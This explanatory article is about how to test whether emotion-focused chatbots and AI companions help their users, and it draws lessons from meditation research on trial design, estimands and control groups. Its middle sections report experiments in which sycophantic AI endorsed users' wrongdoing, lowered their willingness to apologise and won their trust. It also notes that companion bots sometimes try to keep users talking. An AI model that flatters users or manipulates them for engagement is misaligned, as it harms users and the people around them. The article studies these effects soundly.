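# How to measure whether AI that sets out to change people's feelings helps or harms them

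## AI built to change how people feel, and the meditation research that came first

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems exist to change how their users feel. Most are chatbots, which converse in ordinary language using a large language model, a system that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce fitting replies. People turn to them for comfort after a quarrel, for calm before sleep, or for company. To find out whether such a system does its users good, we have to compare how they feel and live after using it with how they would have felt and lived without it. Meditation researchers have faced the same kind of causal question for decades. They met most of the practical obstacles first, and much of what they learned, often from their mistakes, also applies to AI.

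### Companions, coaching tools and general assistants

An AI companion is a conversational system that its maker offers or its user treats as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika users, for example, create and name a character and may talk to it for months. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025) list Replika with Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI, and put the combined users of such services in the hundreds of millions.

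A coaching tool teaches or guides exercises meant to change how the user feels. One example is Ebb, a chatbot inside the meditation app Headspace. According to Headspace, a user can type in a worry about work or several nights of bad sleep at any hour, and Ebb replies and then recommends meditations or other activities. Fast Company Middle East reports that clinical psychologists and data scientists trained Ebb in motivational interviewing, a method of conversation that helps people change their own behaviour. Ebb does not diagnose or give mental health advice.

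General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are sold for work, study and search, but people also use them for comfort. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its assistant Claude is "not designed for emotional support and connection". Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a user who asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. One version of Claude reversed its answer when the user pushed back. A later version said the messages were not clingy, but pointed out the anxious thoughts the user had described throughout the conversation. A person could feel better after either conversation, so relief at the end of a chat is weak evidence that the chat helped.

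### How many people use AI this way

The figures depend heavily on what the pollsters count. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026), a chart from the same survey, shows that 4% used them for companionship. Another Pew chart, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), shows that adults under 30 were twice as likely as adults overall to get emotional support from chatbots.

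Three months later, a survey reported in Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of internet-using US adults had used a language model in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes, which included entertainment and seeking company when lonely. Two-thirds of this group had used AI to entertain themselves, and only a fifth had used it when they felt lonely. That fifth is a little over 5% of internet-using adults, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship, so the two surveys agree fairly well when the definitions match.

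Kirk and colleagues asked 2,028 adults in Britain, chosen to match the census, about using AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. A third had used it for at least one of these in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Among those users, 68% had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT and 5% had used a product designed for companionship. Studies of companion apps alone will therefore miss most of this use.

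Young people are more likely to use AI this way. Gallup surveyed over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). An earlier survey of 1,060 American teenagers by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, reported in Futurism, found that around three in four had tried an AI companion. About a third had used one for social interaction and relationships, ranging from conversation practice to romance.

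Companies' own records give far smaller percentages than surveys because they count conversations or messages, not people. Anthropic classed about 6% of a large sample of Claude conversations from March and April 2026 as requests for personal guidance, a category that includes careers and money. Its 2025 study put emotional and personal conversations at 2.9% of more than 4.5 million, according to DAIR.AI's summary, *Claude for Affective Use*. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages are about relationships and personal reflection, which is nearly 50 million messages a day. Anthropic (2026) also found that on non-working days, Claude's users move from slide decks and business letters towards emotional support and medical questions.

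### Where a chatbot can act on an emotion

Affect is the broad term for how good or bad, and how stirred up or calm, a person feels. Terror is bad and stirred up, boredom is bad and flat, and contentment is good and calm. An emotion is a short episode of affect about something in particular, such as ten minutes of anger at a brother who hung up. A mood lasts for hours or days and may have no clear object. A hypothetical coaching app, used for ten minutes each evening over four weeks, might be sold as making people calmer. It might reliably end a spell of irritation without changing the user's mood over the month, in which case the claim would be true only of the evening.

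Emotion regulation is anything people do to change which emotions they have, when they have them, or how they feel and show them. The standard account is the process model, which the Stanford psychologist James Gross set out in 1998. In this model, an emotion develops in four steps. A person is in a situation, pays attention to part of it, interprets that part, and responds in feeling, body and behaviour. People can regulate an emotion at any of these steps, and they can do so in two ways at the first, by choosing the situation or by changing it. A user of the invented app might, for example, be dreading a Monday meeting with a manager.

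| Stage in Gross's model | What the person does | What the invented app might do on Sunday evening |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the situation | Approaches or avoids it | Talks through whether to go or to ask for another day |
| Changing the situation | Alters the circumstances | Drafts a message asking what the meeting is about |
| Directing attention | Looks at one thing and away from another | Guides the user to listen to the sounds in the room |
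| Reappraising | Finds another meaning in the same facts | Asks what else "we need to talk" could mean |
| Altering the response | Works on the feeling, body or expression directly | Leads five minutes of slow breathing |

The stage matters for testing because people who look equally calm can feel differently. In an experiment also published in 1998, Gross showed people a disgusting film. Those he asked to think about it in a detached way both felt and showed less disgust. Those he asked to hide their reactions also showed less, but they felt no less disgust, and their bodies showed more signs of stress than those of people who simply watched. A coaching tool that taught people to hide their feelings would therefore do well on a test that relied on observers, even if they felt no better.

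Opening the app is also a choice of situation, since someone who spends a lonely Friday evening with an AI companion has not called a friend instead. Gault reports that Gallup's young respondents who scrolled through online content when lonely rated it almost exactly as helpful as others rated spending time with people in person. Yet respondents with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often. These are only correlations, but they fit a familiar pattern in which a remedy brings temporary relief without addressing the cause of the problem. A chatbot that helped the same person plan a visit might bring less relief on Friday but more by the end of the month.

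### What a trial adds

The young people in Gallup's survey who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. Loneliness may have led them to use AI this way, the AI may have affected their social lives, or something else, such as a house move or an illness, may have caused both. The researchers wrote that they could not determine the cause from their data. Chat logs are not enough to determine it either. Anthropic says the transcripts in its own study do not show whom people would have asked instead, or whether the conversation changed anyone's mind.

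The usual solution is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers either to receive the system or to join a control group that goes without it. This spreads people who are lonely, ill or have recently moved about evenly across both groups. If the groups later differ by more than chance would readily produce, the researchers can attribute the difference to the system.

Suppose that 200 people join a trial of the invented coaching app, 100 in each group, and rate their calmness from 0 to 100. Both groups start at an average of 50. After four weeks, the app group averages 61 and the control group 56. The estimated effect of the app is the 5-point difference between the groups, not the full 11-point rise in the app group, because the control group rose by 6 points without the app. People tend to sign up for such things during a bad stretch, so they tend to feel better after a few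 weeks even without help.

Whether a 5-point effect is large depends on how much people's scores usually vary, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. Here the SD is 20 points, so the effect is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 SD. Expressing effects this way lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.25 SD means that the average app user ends up calmer than about 60% of the control group, compared with 50% if the app had no effect.

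Repeating the trial with another 200 people would give a somewhat different result, and a confidence interval shows how different. For these numbers, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 10.5 points, or −0.03 to 0.53 SD units. Intervals calculated this way contain the true effect in 95% of repeated studies. The invented trial is therefore compatible with a useful benefit or none. With 400 people in each group and the same averages, the interval would narrow to about 2 to 8 points and no longer include zero.

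### Why meditation is a close precedent

Meditation similarly entered clinical use first and then the commercial market. Mindfulness-based stress reduction, a training course that combines meditation with related exercises, began in the late 1970s as a complementary therapy for people with physical illnesses. *Mind the Hype* (Van Dam, van Vugt and colleagues, 2018) reported that mindfulness had become part of business practice at Google, a standard psychotherapy in Britain's National Health Service and a school subject for about 6,000 children in London. Research grew too, from about 25 papers a year in the 1990s to more than 400 in 2016, according to *Future directions in meditation research* (Vieten, Wahbeh and colleagues, 2018).

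The two fields share their main difficulties. A drug trial can use a placebo to hide who gets the real treatment, but people know when they are meditating or confiding in a chatbot, so hope and expectation always affect the results. The participants are volunteers, who probably think better of meditation or AI companions than people who don't volunteer. The outcome that matters most is how people feel, which researchers learn mainly by asking them. In both fields, companies' enthusiasm also exceeds the evidence. Headspace has announced that its AI companion, Ebb, is available to more than eight million employees and their families through over 2,000 companies. In *Real-World Use of a Mental Health AI Companion*, Callahan, Tanner and colleagues (2026), nearly all of them Headspace employees, described patterns of engagement with Ebb and left the link between engagement and clinical outcomes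 for future research.

Meditation research had been in the same position. Brown University's *Experts call for more rigor, less hype, for mindfulness and meditation* (2017), a summary of Van Dam's article, reports that researchers had taken only 30% of mindfulness-based treatments past the first of the stages that the US National Institutes of Health uses for clinical research. They had tested only 9% in a research clinic against an active control, a comparison group that does something else with similar time, attention and plausibility. Without an active control, a study cannot separate the effects of meditation from those of a kind teacher, a weekly appointment and the feeling of doing something about one's troubles.

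Meditation research is a limited precedent for studying chatbots. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, name three properties that they think make chatbots riskier than earlier technologies: chatbots adapt to the user, they keep information about the user between conversations, and users readily see them as human. Each property also makes a trial harder to interpret. A good meditation teacher adapts too, but a recorded course gives every listener the same words, while a chatbot has a different conversation with each user. Because the chatbot keeps information about the user, the system a person talks to in the fourth week differs from the one they used in the first, even if the company has changed nothing.

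A meditation class meets at set times, while an AI companion is available at any hour, including when a user is most upset and nobody else is awake. That might be its greatest benefit. But it also means that users decide how much to use it, and those who are doing worst may well use it most. A simple comparison of heavy and light users would then make even a helpful system look harmful.

Meditation apps, like AI companions, depend on subscriptions, but a conversation offers many more ways to hold someone's interest than a recording does. Anthropic, which sells such systems itself, has warned that business incentives could lead AI to exploit users' emotions for engagement or revenue. This can also happen without anyone intending it. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models to win people's approval in brief exchanges, then release them into use that goes on for months.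 In the Elon University survey, 51% of companion users agreed that talking to AI makes them feel better when they are stressed or upset, and 27% said that their bot at times wants to keep them talking. Frequent use is poor evidence of benefit, because a person who opens a companion every day may be getting help or may be finding it hard to stop. In a meditation trial, daily practice at least shows that a participant is following the course.

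### One word for many treatments

Van Dam and his fourteen co-authors, most of them meditation researchers, objected that "mindfulness" had no agreed technical definition, though they did not conclude that meditation fails to work. People used the word for a mental faculty, for the practice of sitting and attending to the breath, and for a score on a questionnaire (whose validity is a separate problem). Under such broad terms, they wrote, a five-minute exercise from a phone app could pass for the same thing as a three-month retreat. Courses differed in hours per day, total length and content, and the abstracts of papers often left this out. Some researchers used "novice" for people who had never meditated, and others used it for people with a few hundred hours of practice.

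Loose terms make averages misleading. Suppose a retreat helps a great deal and the phone exercise does nothing. A review that pools them will report a modest benefit of "meditation", which is true of neither but which the app's makers can quote. Loose terms may also help explain why specialists read the same literature so differently. Vieten and colleagues wrote in 2018 that large reviews show eight-week courses reducing stress and increasing well-being, even against active comparisons. Van Dam, in Brown University's summary, called the results of the few large studies "equivocal at best".

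As a remedy, Van Dam and colleagues proposed that researchers say exactly which practice they tested and what instructions people received, and ask which particular mental and physical functions change. They compared this with the study of intelligence, where psychologists got further by measuring specific abilities than by arguing over the general word. Progress has been slow. In *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators*, Ehmann, Sezer and colleagues (2025) still count inconsistent terms among the field's key challenges, and they offer a classification of practices to address the problem. They see strong evidence that mindfulness can treat depression, anxiety and pain, but say gains in well-being are often small and short-lived.

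The word "chatbot" is now at least as loose as "mindfulness" was. Mitchell and colleagues use it for both ChatGPT and Character.AI, which is reasonable in a general discussion but would be too vague in the description of a trial. "Companion" has the same problem. Common Sense Media's definition excludes assistants like ChatGPT, while 83% of the companion users in Elon University's survey had used ChatGPT. Headspace calls Ebb an "empathetic AI companion", though its function is closer to coaching.

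Brand names do not solve the problem, because the product can change while the name stays the same. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 gave sycophantic answers (too much agreement or praise) about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. For their trials, they adjusted one model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and confiding. All five would count as "a chatbot", and even as the same model.

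Mitchell and colleagues recommend treating the model as an intervention, like a drug or a course of therapy, whose effects on people can be measured. That requires an exact description of the intervention. For the invented coaching app, it would include the underlying model and its version, the company's standing instructions, whether the app stores past conversations, what reminders it sends, and how many minutes people actually spent on each exercise. If researchers test the app with its memory off, and the company then sells it with memory on and a newer model, buyers get an untested treatment.

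## Stating what would count as benefit or harm

A claim that a trial can test describes the product exactly and states which people will feel better, compared with what, in what way and by when. "It makes people feel better" leaves out these details. Statisticians call the effect that a trial sets out to measure the estimand. In *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises drug companies to define the estimand in advance, so that nobody misreads the result.

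### A claim in five parts

For an AI system, the definition has to cover who uses it, which version they use and how, what the researchers compare it with, which outcome they measure and when, and how they count people who stop using it. The FDA's list combines the product and the comparison into one item and adds the statistic that sums up the result, usually a difference between averages.

For the invented coaching app, which its maker sells as making people calmer, a testable version of the claim might look like this:

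| Part | The invented app's claim |
|---|---|
| Who | Adults who have felt stressed on most days of the past month |
| Which version, used how | Version 2.1, with memory of past conversations switched on and one reminder at 9 p.m., for ten minutes each evening over four weeks |
| Compared with what | The same four weeks without the app |
| Which outcome, when | Calmness over the fourth week, which people rate from 0 to 100 when the week ends |
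| How to count people who stop | Everyone assigned to the app stays in the app group's average, even those who give up after two evenings |

The full claim is that stressed adults who get version 2.1 will, on average, rate their fourth week as calmer than similar adults who go without it, even counting those who stopped using it. Changing any row changes the claim. A result for stressed adults might not hold for teenagers or people with severe depression, and the choice of comparison can determine whether the app looks helpful or harmful.

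The last row can change the answer a good deal. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* (Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues, 2025) describes two imaginary trials of the same internet programme for depression. Both admit the same kind of patient, use a waiting list as the control and measure symptoms after eight weeks. In Trial A, the researchers collect scores only while people are using the programme, and estimate the missing scores from the earlier ones. In Trial B, they collect a score from everyone. Trial A therefore estimates what would happen if nobody quit. People often quit because a programme isn't helping them, so that estimate is probably too optimistic.

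In the previous section's trial of the invented app, the 100 people in the app group averaged 61 for calmness, and the control group averaged 56. Suppose that 70 of the app users kept going and averaged 64, while the 30 who stopped averaged 54. The effect across everyone is 5 points, or 0.25 SD. If the company counts only the 70 who kept going, it can report 8 points, or 0.4 SD. That figure isn't right even for people who keep going, because the control group still includes people who would have stopped.

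A person who stops using the app can still take part in the study. Someone who deletes it on the third day can rate her calmness in the fourth week if the researchers ask her by phone or email instead of inside the app. Heinrich and colleagues recommend considering such separate assessment. They also think that many trials of internet programmes probably measure the effect of making a programme available, since users often decide how much of it to do. This is a sensible effect to measure for a commercial app, because customers buy access. Counting everyone who stops as a failure would be a poor rule, since some people will stop because they feel fine.

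The *MELODY trial*, which compares melatonin, a digital treatment for insomnia and a placebo pill in young people with depressive symptoms, gives a real example of a claim of this kind. Its researchers plan to include every eligible person they randomise. They will compare how far clinicians' ratings of depression change between the start and week 12, and will use those ratings whatever else happens in between. Such statements are still optional. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, notes that its experts considered asking for one in every report but did not reach a consensus.

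### Better in one way, worse in another

The invented app's claim is about calmness over one week. Other outcomes matter too, and they can get worse while calmness improves. For example, a user who has fallen behind with her rent and dreads her landlord's letters might feel calmer after each session, so her mood at 9.15 p.m. improves. If she also stops opening the letters, the debt grows, and her mood over the next few months may well get worse.

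The symptoms of a woman using the app might improve for a while. She may sleep through the night and have fewer panic attacks. Her daily functioning could decline over the same weeks if, for example, she falls behind on bills or gets to work late. Her relationships might suffer if she now talks to the app in the evenings instead of to her sister.

The last outcome is her considered approval, which is whether she is glad of the change once she knows all its effects. This differs from the five-star rating she might give the app after a good session. Mitchell and colleagues likewise list product satisfaction questionnaires separately from well-being questionnaires. They also note recent work on how users may overestimate a model's benefits and misjudge their dependence on it.

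### When an unpleasant feeling is worth having

Some unpleasant emotions are apt, meaning they fit what has happened. Grief fits the death of a friend, and few people would want a pill that removed it on the day of the funeral. Others are useful. The tenant's dread of the letters is useful if it gets her to ring her landlord, but not if it only keeps her awake.

Guilt can be both a benefit and a harm. According to *A Theory of Guilt Appeals*, a review of research on guilt, people feel guilty when they think they have broken one of their own moral rules and harmed someone, and the feeling can lead them to confess or apologise. *Mindfulness meditation reduces guilt and prosocial reparation* (Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal, 2022) used eight experiments with more than 1,400 people to test whether meditation weakens that urge.

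*Got Guilt?*, an account from the Foster School of Business, describes one of the experiments. Participants wrote about a time they had wronged someone, and some of them then meditated. Everyone then divided an imaginary $100 among a birthday present for that person, a charity for flood victims and themselves. Those who had meditated put 17% less towards the present, and the researchers traced the difference to reduced guilt. In another experiment, people listened to a recording about either attending to the breath or wishing others well, which is known as loving-kindness meditation. The loving-kindness group had stronger intentions to get in touch and apologise.

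These experiments show that a technique can relieve a feeling and also weaken the good behaviour that the feeling would have prompted. The exercises were short and the money was imaginary, so this is not evidence that regular meditators treat people worse. The experiments also suggest that the content of an exercise matters. If the invented app leads its user through slow breathing after she has been unkind to her sister, a trial should check whether she still apologises.

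Some contemplative traditions would not measure success by how pleasant people feel. Early Buddhist instructions on mindfulness teach people to notice pleasant, painful and neutral feelings alike, without clinging to pleasure or fighting pain. *Mindfulness and media-driven prosociality* gives the common modern definition of mindfulness as non-judgmental awareness of present experience. By that standard, an evening spent sitting with grief could go well even if the person's mood score did not change. Hafenbrack told PsyPost, in *Mindfulness meditation reduces prosocial reparative behaviors* (2022), that many modern versions have toned down or dropped the philosophy that encouraged people to treat others well. An app that borrows only the breathing exercise may therefore calm people without serving the practice's original purpose.

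### The sycophancy experiments

AI systems can relieve guilt more directly, by telling users that they did nothing wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared replies from 11 language models with human replies to similar requests for advice, and found that the models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often. The study also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

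They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum, again one where readers had blamed the person asking. Each participant read one reply, which either endorsed that person's behaviour or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to approve or disapprove of their behaviour.

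Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The repair questions were whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint). The table shows the effect of the approving replies compared with the disapproving ones, with 95% confidence intervals.

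| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

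In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Three-quarters of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read an approving one. Neither a warm style nor a label naming a human author significantly changed the ratings in the table. The effects were smallest in the live chats, which are the closest of the three to ordinary use.

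Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted their source more and said they were more likely to go back to it. A company that judged its chatbot by user ratings would therefore have chosen the version that left people less willing to reconcile.

### Compared with a chatbot that disapproves

Tappin objects to the comparison in the essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*. In the live chats, the researchers had instructed the disapproving chatbot to view the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Outside the experiment, few people would have discussed their quarrel with an adviser instructed to condemn them. The approving chatbot might have caused most of the 0.49-point drop, or the disapproving one might have pushed people towards apologising while the approving one had very little effect. The experiment cannot distinguish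 between these possibilities.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval. The objection has less force for the imagined disputes, because there the disapproving reply matched the verdict of people with no stake in them. It has more force for the live chats, because Cheng and colleagues had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts. Greater willingness to apologise is a benefit only if an apology is due, and nobody knew which participants owed one.

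A later study, which shares two authors with the *Science* paper, included a neutral chatbot. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers made the neutral version by using a second step to remove praise and agreement from each reply.

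People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations than people who used the neutral one. By the end of the study, the two groups did not differ in emotional well-being. But the sycophantic group was slightly less satisfied with its real-world social contact (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD), though it had not spent less time with other people. Whether the chatbot appears to help or harm people therefore depends on which outcome is measured. The researchers had registered satisfaction with social contact as an exploratory measure. They had also picked topics on which the user was doing or considering something unwise, so the result may not hold for conversations about milder topics.

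In an extra experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make users blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one conversation with the neutral chatbot. This gives Tappin's objection some support but does not settle the matter, because blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, and the researchers did not repeat the questions about repair.

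### The case for relief, and for letting users judge

Relief from pain is still good for a person, even if nothing else in their life improves. Hafenbrack himself compares short meditations to taking an aspirin for a headache. Many unpleasant feelings are also neither apt nor useful. People with depression often feel guilty about things they did not do, and a woman who has left a violent partner may feel guilty for leaving. A chatbot that made her less willing to "repair" that relationship would probably help her.

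An evaluator who counts a missing apology as harm is also taking sides in a quarrel after hearing only one person's account. Adults choose their friends, religion and evening entertainment without proving that these choices improve them. If someone likes her chatbot and says it helps, a researcher needs a good reason to overrule her.

The main reason is that she may not know what the chatbot is doing. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair. Stanford University (2026) gives an example of why sycophancy can be hard to spot. A user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called his actions "unconventional" and suggested they came from a wish to understand the relationship "beyond material or financial contribution". It never told him he was right, but it did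 little to discourage him.

Warning people about sycophancy does not seem to be enough to prevent its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. These people trusted the chatbot a little less, but the warning did not reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends.

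Users may still have good reasons for their choice. In another of the experiments with a neutral chatbot, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Someone who wants to feel understood and picks the chatbot that best makes her feel that way has not made a mistake. Her approval carries the most weight when she has tried the alternatives and seen how her weeks went with each. Even then, it cannot show whether the chatbot was good for other people, such as the sister who never got an apology.

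### What three accounts of well-being would measure

This disagreement reflects an older one about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonists hold that only pleasant and unpleasant experience matters in the end. A hedonist evaluator would ask people how they feel at many moments over a long period and add up the answers. Suppose the app improves a user's mood by 10 points for one hour each evening, but the problems she puts off lower it by 1 point for the other 15 hours she is awake. The daily total is 10 − 15 = −5, so a hedonist would say that the app harms her, even though she feels better during the sessions.

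On desire-based accounts, a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants, and many versions count only the wants she would keep if she were well informed. An evaluator using such an account would ask users at the start what they hope will change, then check whether it did and whether they are glad. Asking at the start matters because the product may change what people want, and people can keep wanting something they no longer enjoy.

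On objective accounts of well-being, some things, such as friendship, health and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued against hedonism in 1974 by imagining a machine that could supply any experience a person liked. Many people say they would refuse to plug in for life, because they want real friends and not just the experience of having them. An evaluator who accepted an objective account would measure the friendships themselves, for instance by asking a user's friends as well as the user.

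Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, recommend measures that suit this approach. They build on Tyler VanderWeele's division of a flourishing life into six areas: happiness and satisfaction, physical and mental health, purpose, good character, relationships, and financial security. Ruan and colleagues warn against adding these up in a way that lets a gain in one hide a serious loss in another. It is hard to settle who should draw up the list, and they say that this needs democratic discussion. Nobody has yet tested their framework in a trial.

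An evaluator can often avoid choosing between the three accounts. If users of the invented app are calmer months later, approve of the change and get on with their families as well as before, that is a benefit on all three. The company could write a separate five-part claim for each of these outcomes before the trial starts. The result is harder to judge if calmness rises by 5 points but close relationships get slightly worse. A hedonist would count the damage to relationships only to the extent that it makes someone's life less pleasant, now or later, while on an objective account it is a loss even if nobody minds. The company should therefore say in advance how much damage to relationships it would accept for that much calm.

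## Choosing what to compare the system with

In the claim about the invented coaching app, the comparison was four weeks without the app, which doesn't specify what people would do instead. At 9 p.m., some might watch television or write in a diary, and others might ring a sister or ask ChatGPT. Tappin therefore argues that a chatbot has no fixed effect of its own. Changing the alternative can change the size of the effect, or even turn a benefit into a harm.

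### How the alternative can reverse the result

Suppose another invented trial of the app measures mood from 0 to 100 and randomly assigns people to four groups. Over four weeks, average mood rises by 8 points with the app, 1 point on a waiting list, 5 points with journalling and 9 points with texting a peer. The same 8-point rise with the app then gives an effect of 8 − 1 = +7 points against the waiting list, 8 − 5 = +3 against journalling and 8 − 9 = −1 against texting.

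The −1 means that people who open the app instead of texting a peer end up slightly worse off than if they had texted, even though the app's users gained 8 points on average. It doesn't apply to people who would otherwise have lain awake worrying. The company could truthfully advertise the +7, but a college choosing between buying the app and pairing up its students would need the −1.

Tappin compares this with medicine, where researchers test new drugs against the standard treatment because that is what patients would otherwise get. A drug can work better than a placebo but worse than the existing treatment. To learn what chatbots do to people in general, he thinks the right comparison is whatever those people would otherwise have been doing, though he doesn't think one comparison is right for every purpose.

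It is hard to find out what people would do without the system. Records of online activity miss what people do offline, and people remember their own habits poorly. The alternatives also change as chatbots spread. Tappin points out that the friend you would have called may be busy talking to her own chatbot. An ordinary trial cannot detect that kind of effect because it randomises individuals, so the people around the control group still use chatbots.

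### What each comparison can tell us

Researchers have seven main options, and each answers a different question about the invented app.

| Comparison | What the control group does for four weeks | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | Gets nothing yet, but expects the app afterwards | Is having the app now better than waiting for it? |
| Usual life | Carries on as before, with no promise of the app | Does offering the app improve on what people already do? |
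| Journalling | Writes about the day for ten minutes each evening | Does the app do more than a quiet ten minutes of putting feelings into words? |
| Neutral chatbot | Talks to the same model without the coaching | Does the coaching add anything to the conversation? |
| Sham exercise | Follows a convincing exercise that lacks the supposed active ingredient | Does that ingredient matter? |
| Another person | Texts a peer each evening | Can the app do as much as human company? |
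| Established treatment | Takes a course of therapy that earlier trials support | Could the app replace the therapy? |

A waiting list is cheap, and it makes recruitment easier because everyone gets the app in the end. But it may make people feel worse than if they had never heard of the trial. Tappin mentions research suggesting this, and thinks it makes sense because it is stressful to know that you could be getting treatment and aren't. People on a list may also put off looking for other help. Either effect would make the app look better than it is. But a waiting list is a realistic comparison for people who face months of waiting for a therapist.

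Letting the control group carry on with their usual lives avoids the promise, but researchers need to record the various things they do. If a third of the group talk to ChatGPT about their day, the trial partly compares one chatbot with another. When participants already rely on a chatbot, researchers can also ask some of them to give it up.

Journalling, a neutral chatbot and a sham exercise are all active controls, although people may still expect more from the app. A neutral chatbot is hard to build because neutral replies can seem unkind. If a user writes that her father is ill and the chatbot answers with two dry sentences about hospital visiting hours, she may feel worse than if she had talked to nobody. The app would then do better than the control partly because the control made users feel worse.

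Comparing the system with another person tests more than the words in the messages. A peer can also remember the user's exam, need comfort himself and suggest lunch. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of the words have to remove these differences, but a college that wants to help its students would want to keep them.

Comparing the app with an established treatment sets the highest standard and requires a different kind of test. The app may be much worse than therapy even if a small trial finds no significant difference between them. Researchers have to say beforehand how much worse they would accept, for example 2 points on a mood scale, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference (app minus therapy) lies above −2. None of the AI trials in this section made such a comparison.

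### What active controls did to meditation findings

In 2014, Madhav Goyal and colleagues published the best-known review of meditation against active controls in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They excluded trials whose only control was a waiting list or usual care, which left 47 trials with 3,515 participants. After about eight weeks, mindfulness programmes had reduced anxiety by 0.38 SD and depression by 0.30 SD more than controls that offered similar time and attention. Three to six months later, the differences were a little over 0.2 SD. The reviewers found little or no evidence of an effect on positive mood, attention or sleep, and no evidence that meditation worked better than drugs, exercise or other behavioural therapies.

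Meditation therefore still had a modest effect on anxiety and depression against the tougher comparison, but many of the wider claims had little support. Both kinds of comparison matter to someone deciding whether to meditate. The results against attention controls suggest she may gain something if she would otherwise do nothing, but the review gives her no reason to give up running for meditation.

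Some researchers built a control course to match mindfulness-based stress reduction. Donal MacCoon and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison published a test of this course, the Health Enhancement Program, in 2012. It had the same number and length of classes, similar homework and teachers who believed in what they taught, but people learned about exercise, balance, nutrition and music therapy instead of meditation. The researchers randomly assigned 63 people to one course or the other. On questionnaires, both groups reported less distress and anxiety and fewer medical symptoms, and the groups did not differ.

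A matched course does not always remove the difference. In 2016, Stuart Eisendrath and colleagues reported a trial with 173 people whose depression had persisted despite medication. Those who took a mindfulness-based course improved by 37% on a clinician's rating of depression, compared with 25% for those who took the Health Enhancement Program. The two trials' results might differ because of the patients, the outcome measured or the number of people, so a result from one group of users may not apply to another.

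Apps make a close match easier, because a company can put two sets of recordings in the same app. Noone and Hogan (2018), in *A randomised active-controlled trial to examine the effects of an online mindfulness intervention*, did this with Headspace. They asked 91 students in Galway, none of whom had meditated before, to complete 30 ten-minute sessions over six weeks. One group received a mindfulness course. The other received a sham, in which the same narrator asked them to close their eyes and led a breathing exercise, but didn't teach them how to direct their awareness. Headspace supplied access codes labelled only A and B, and told the researchers which was which after they had analysed the data. Students in both groups believed they were meditating. Such trials can therefore hide from participants which treatment they are getting, if the sham is convincing enough.

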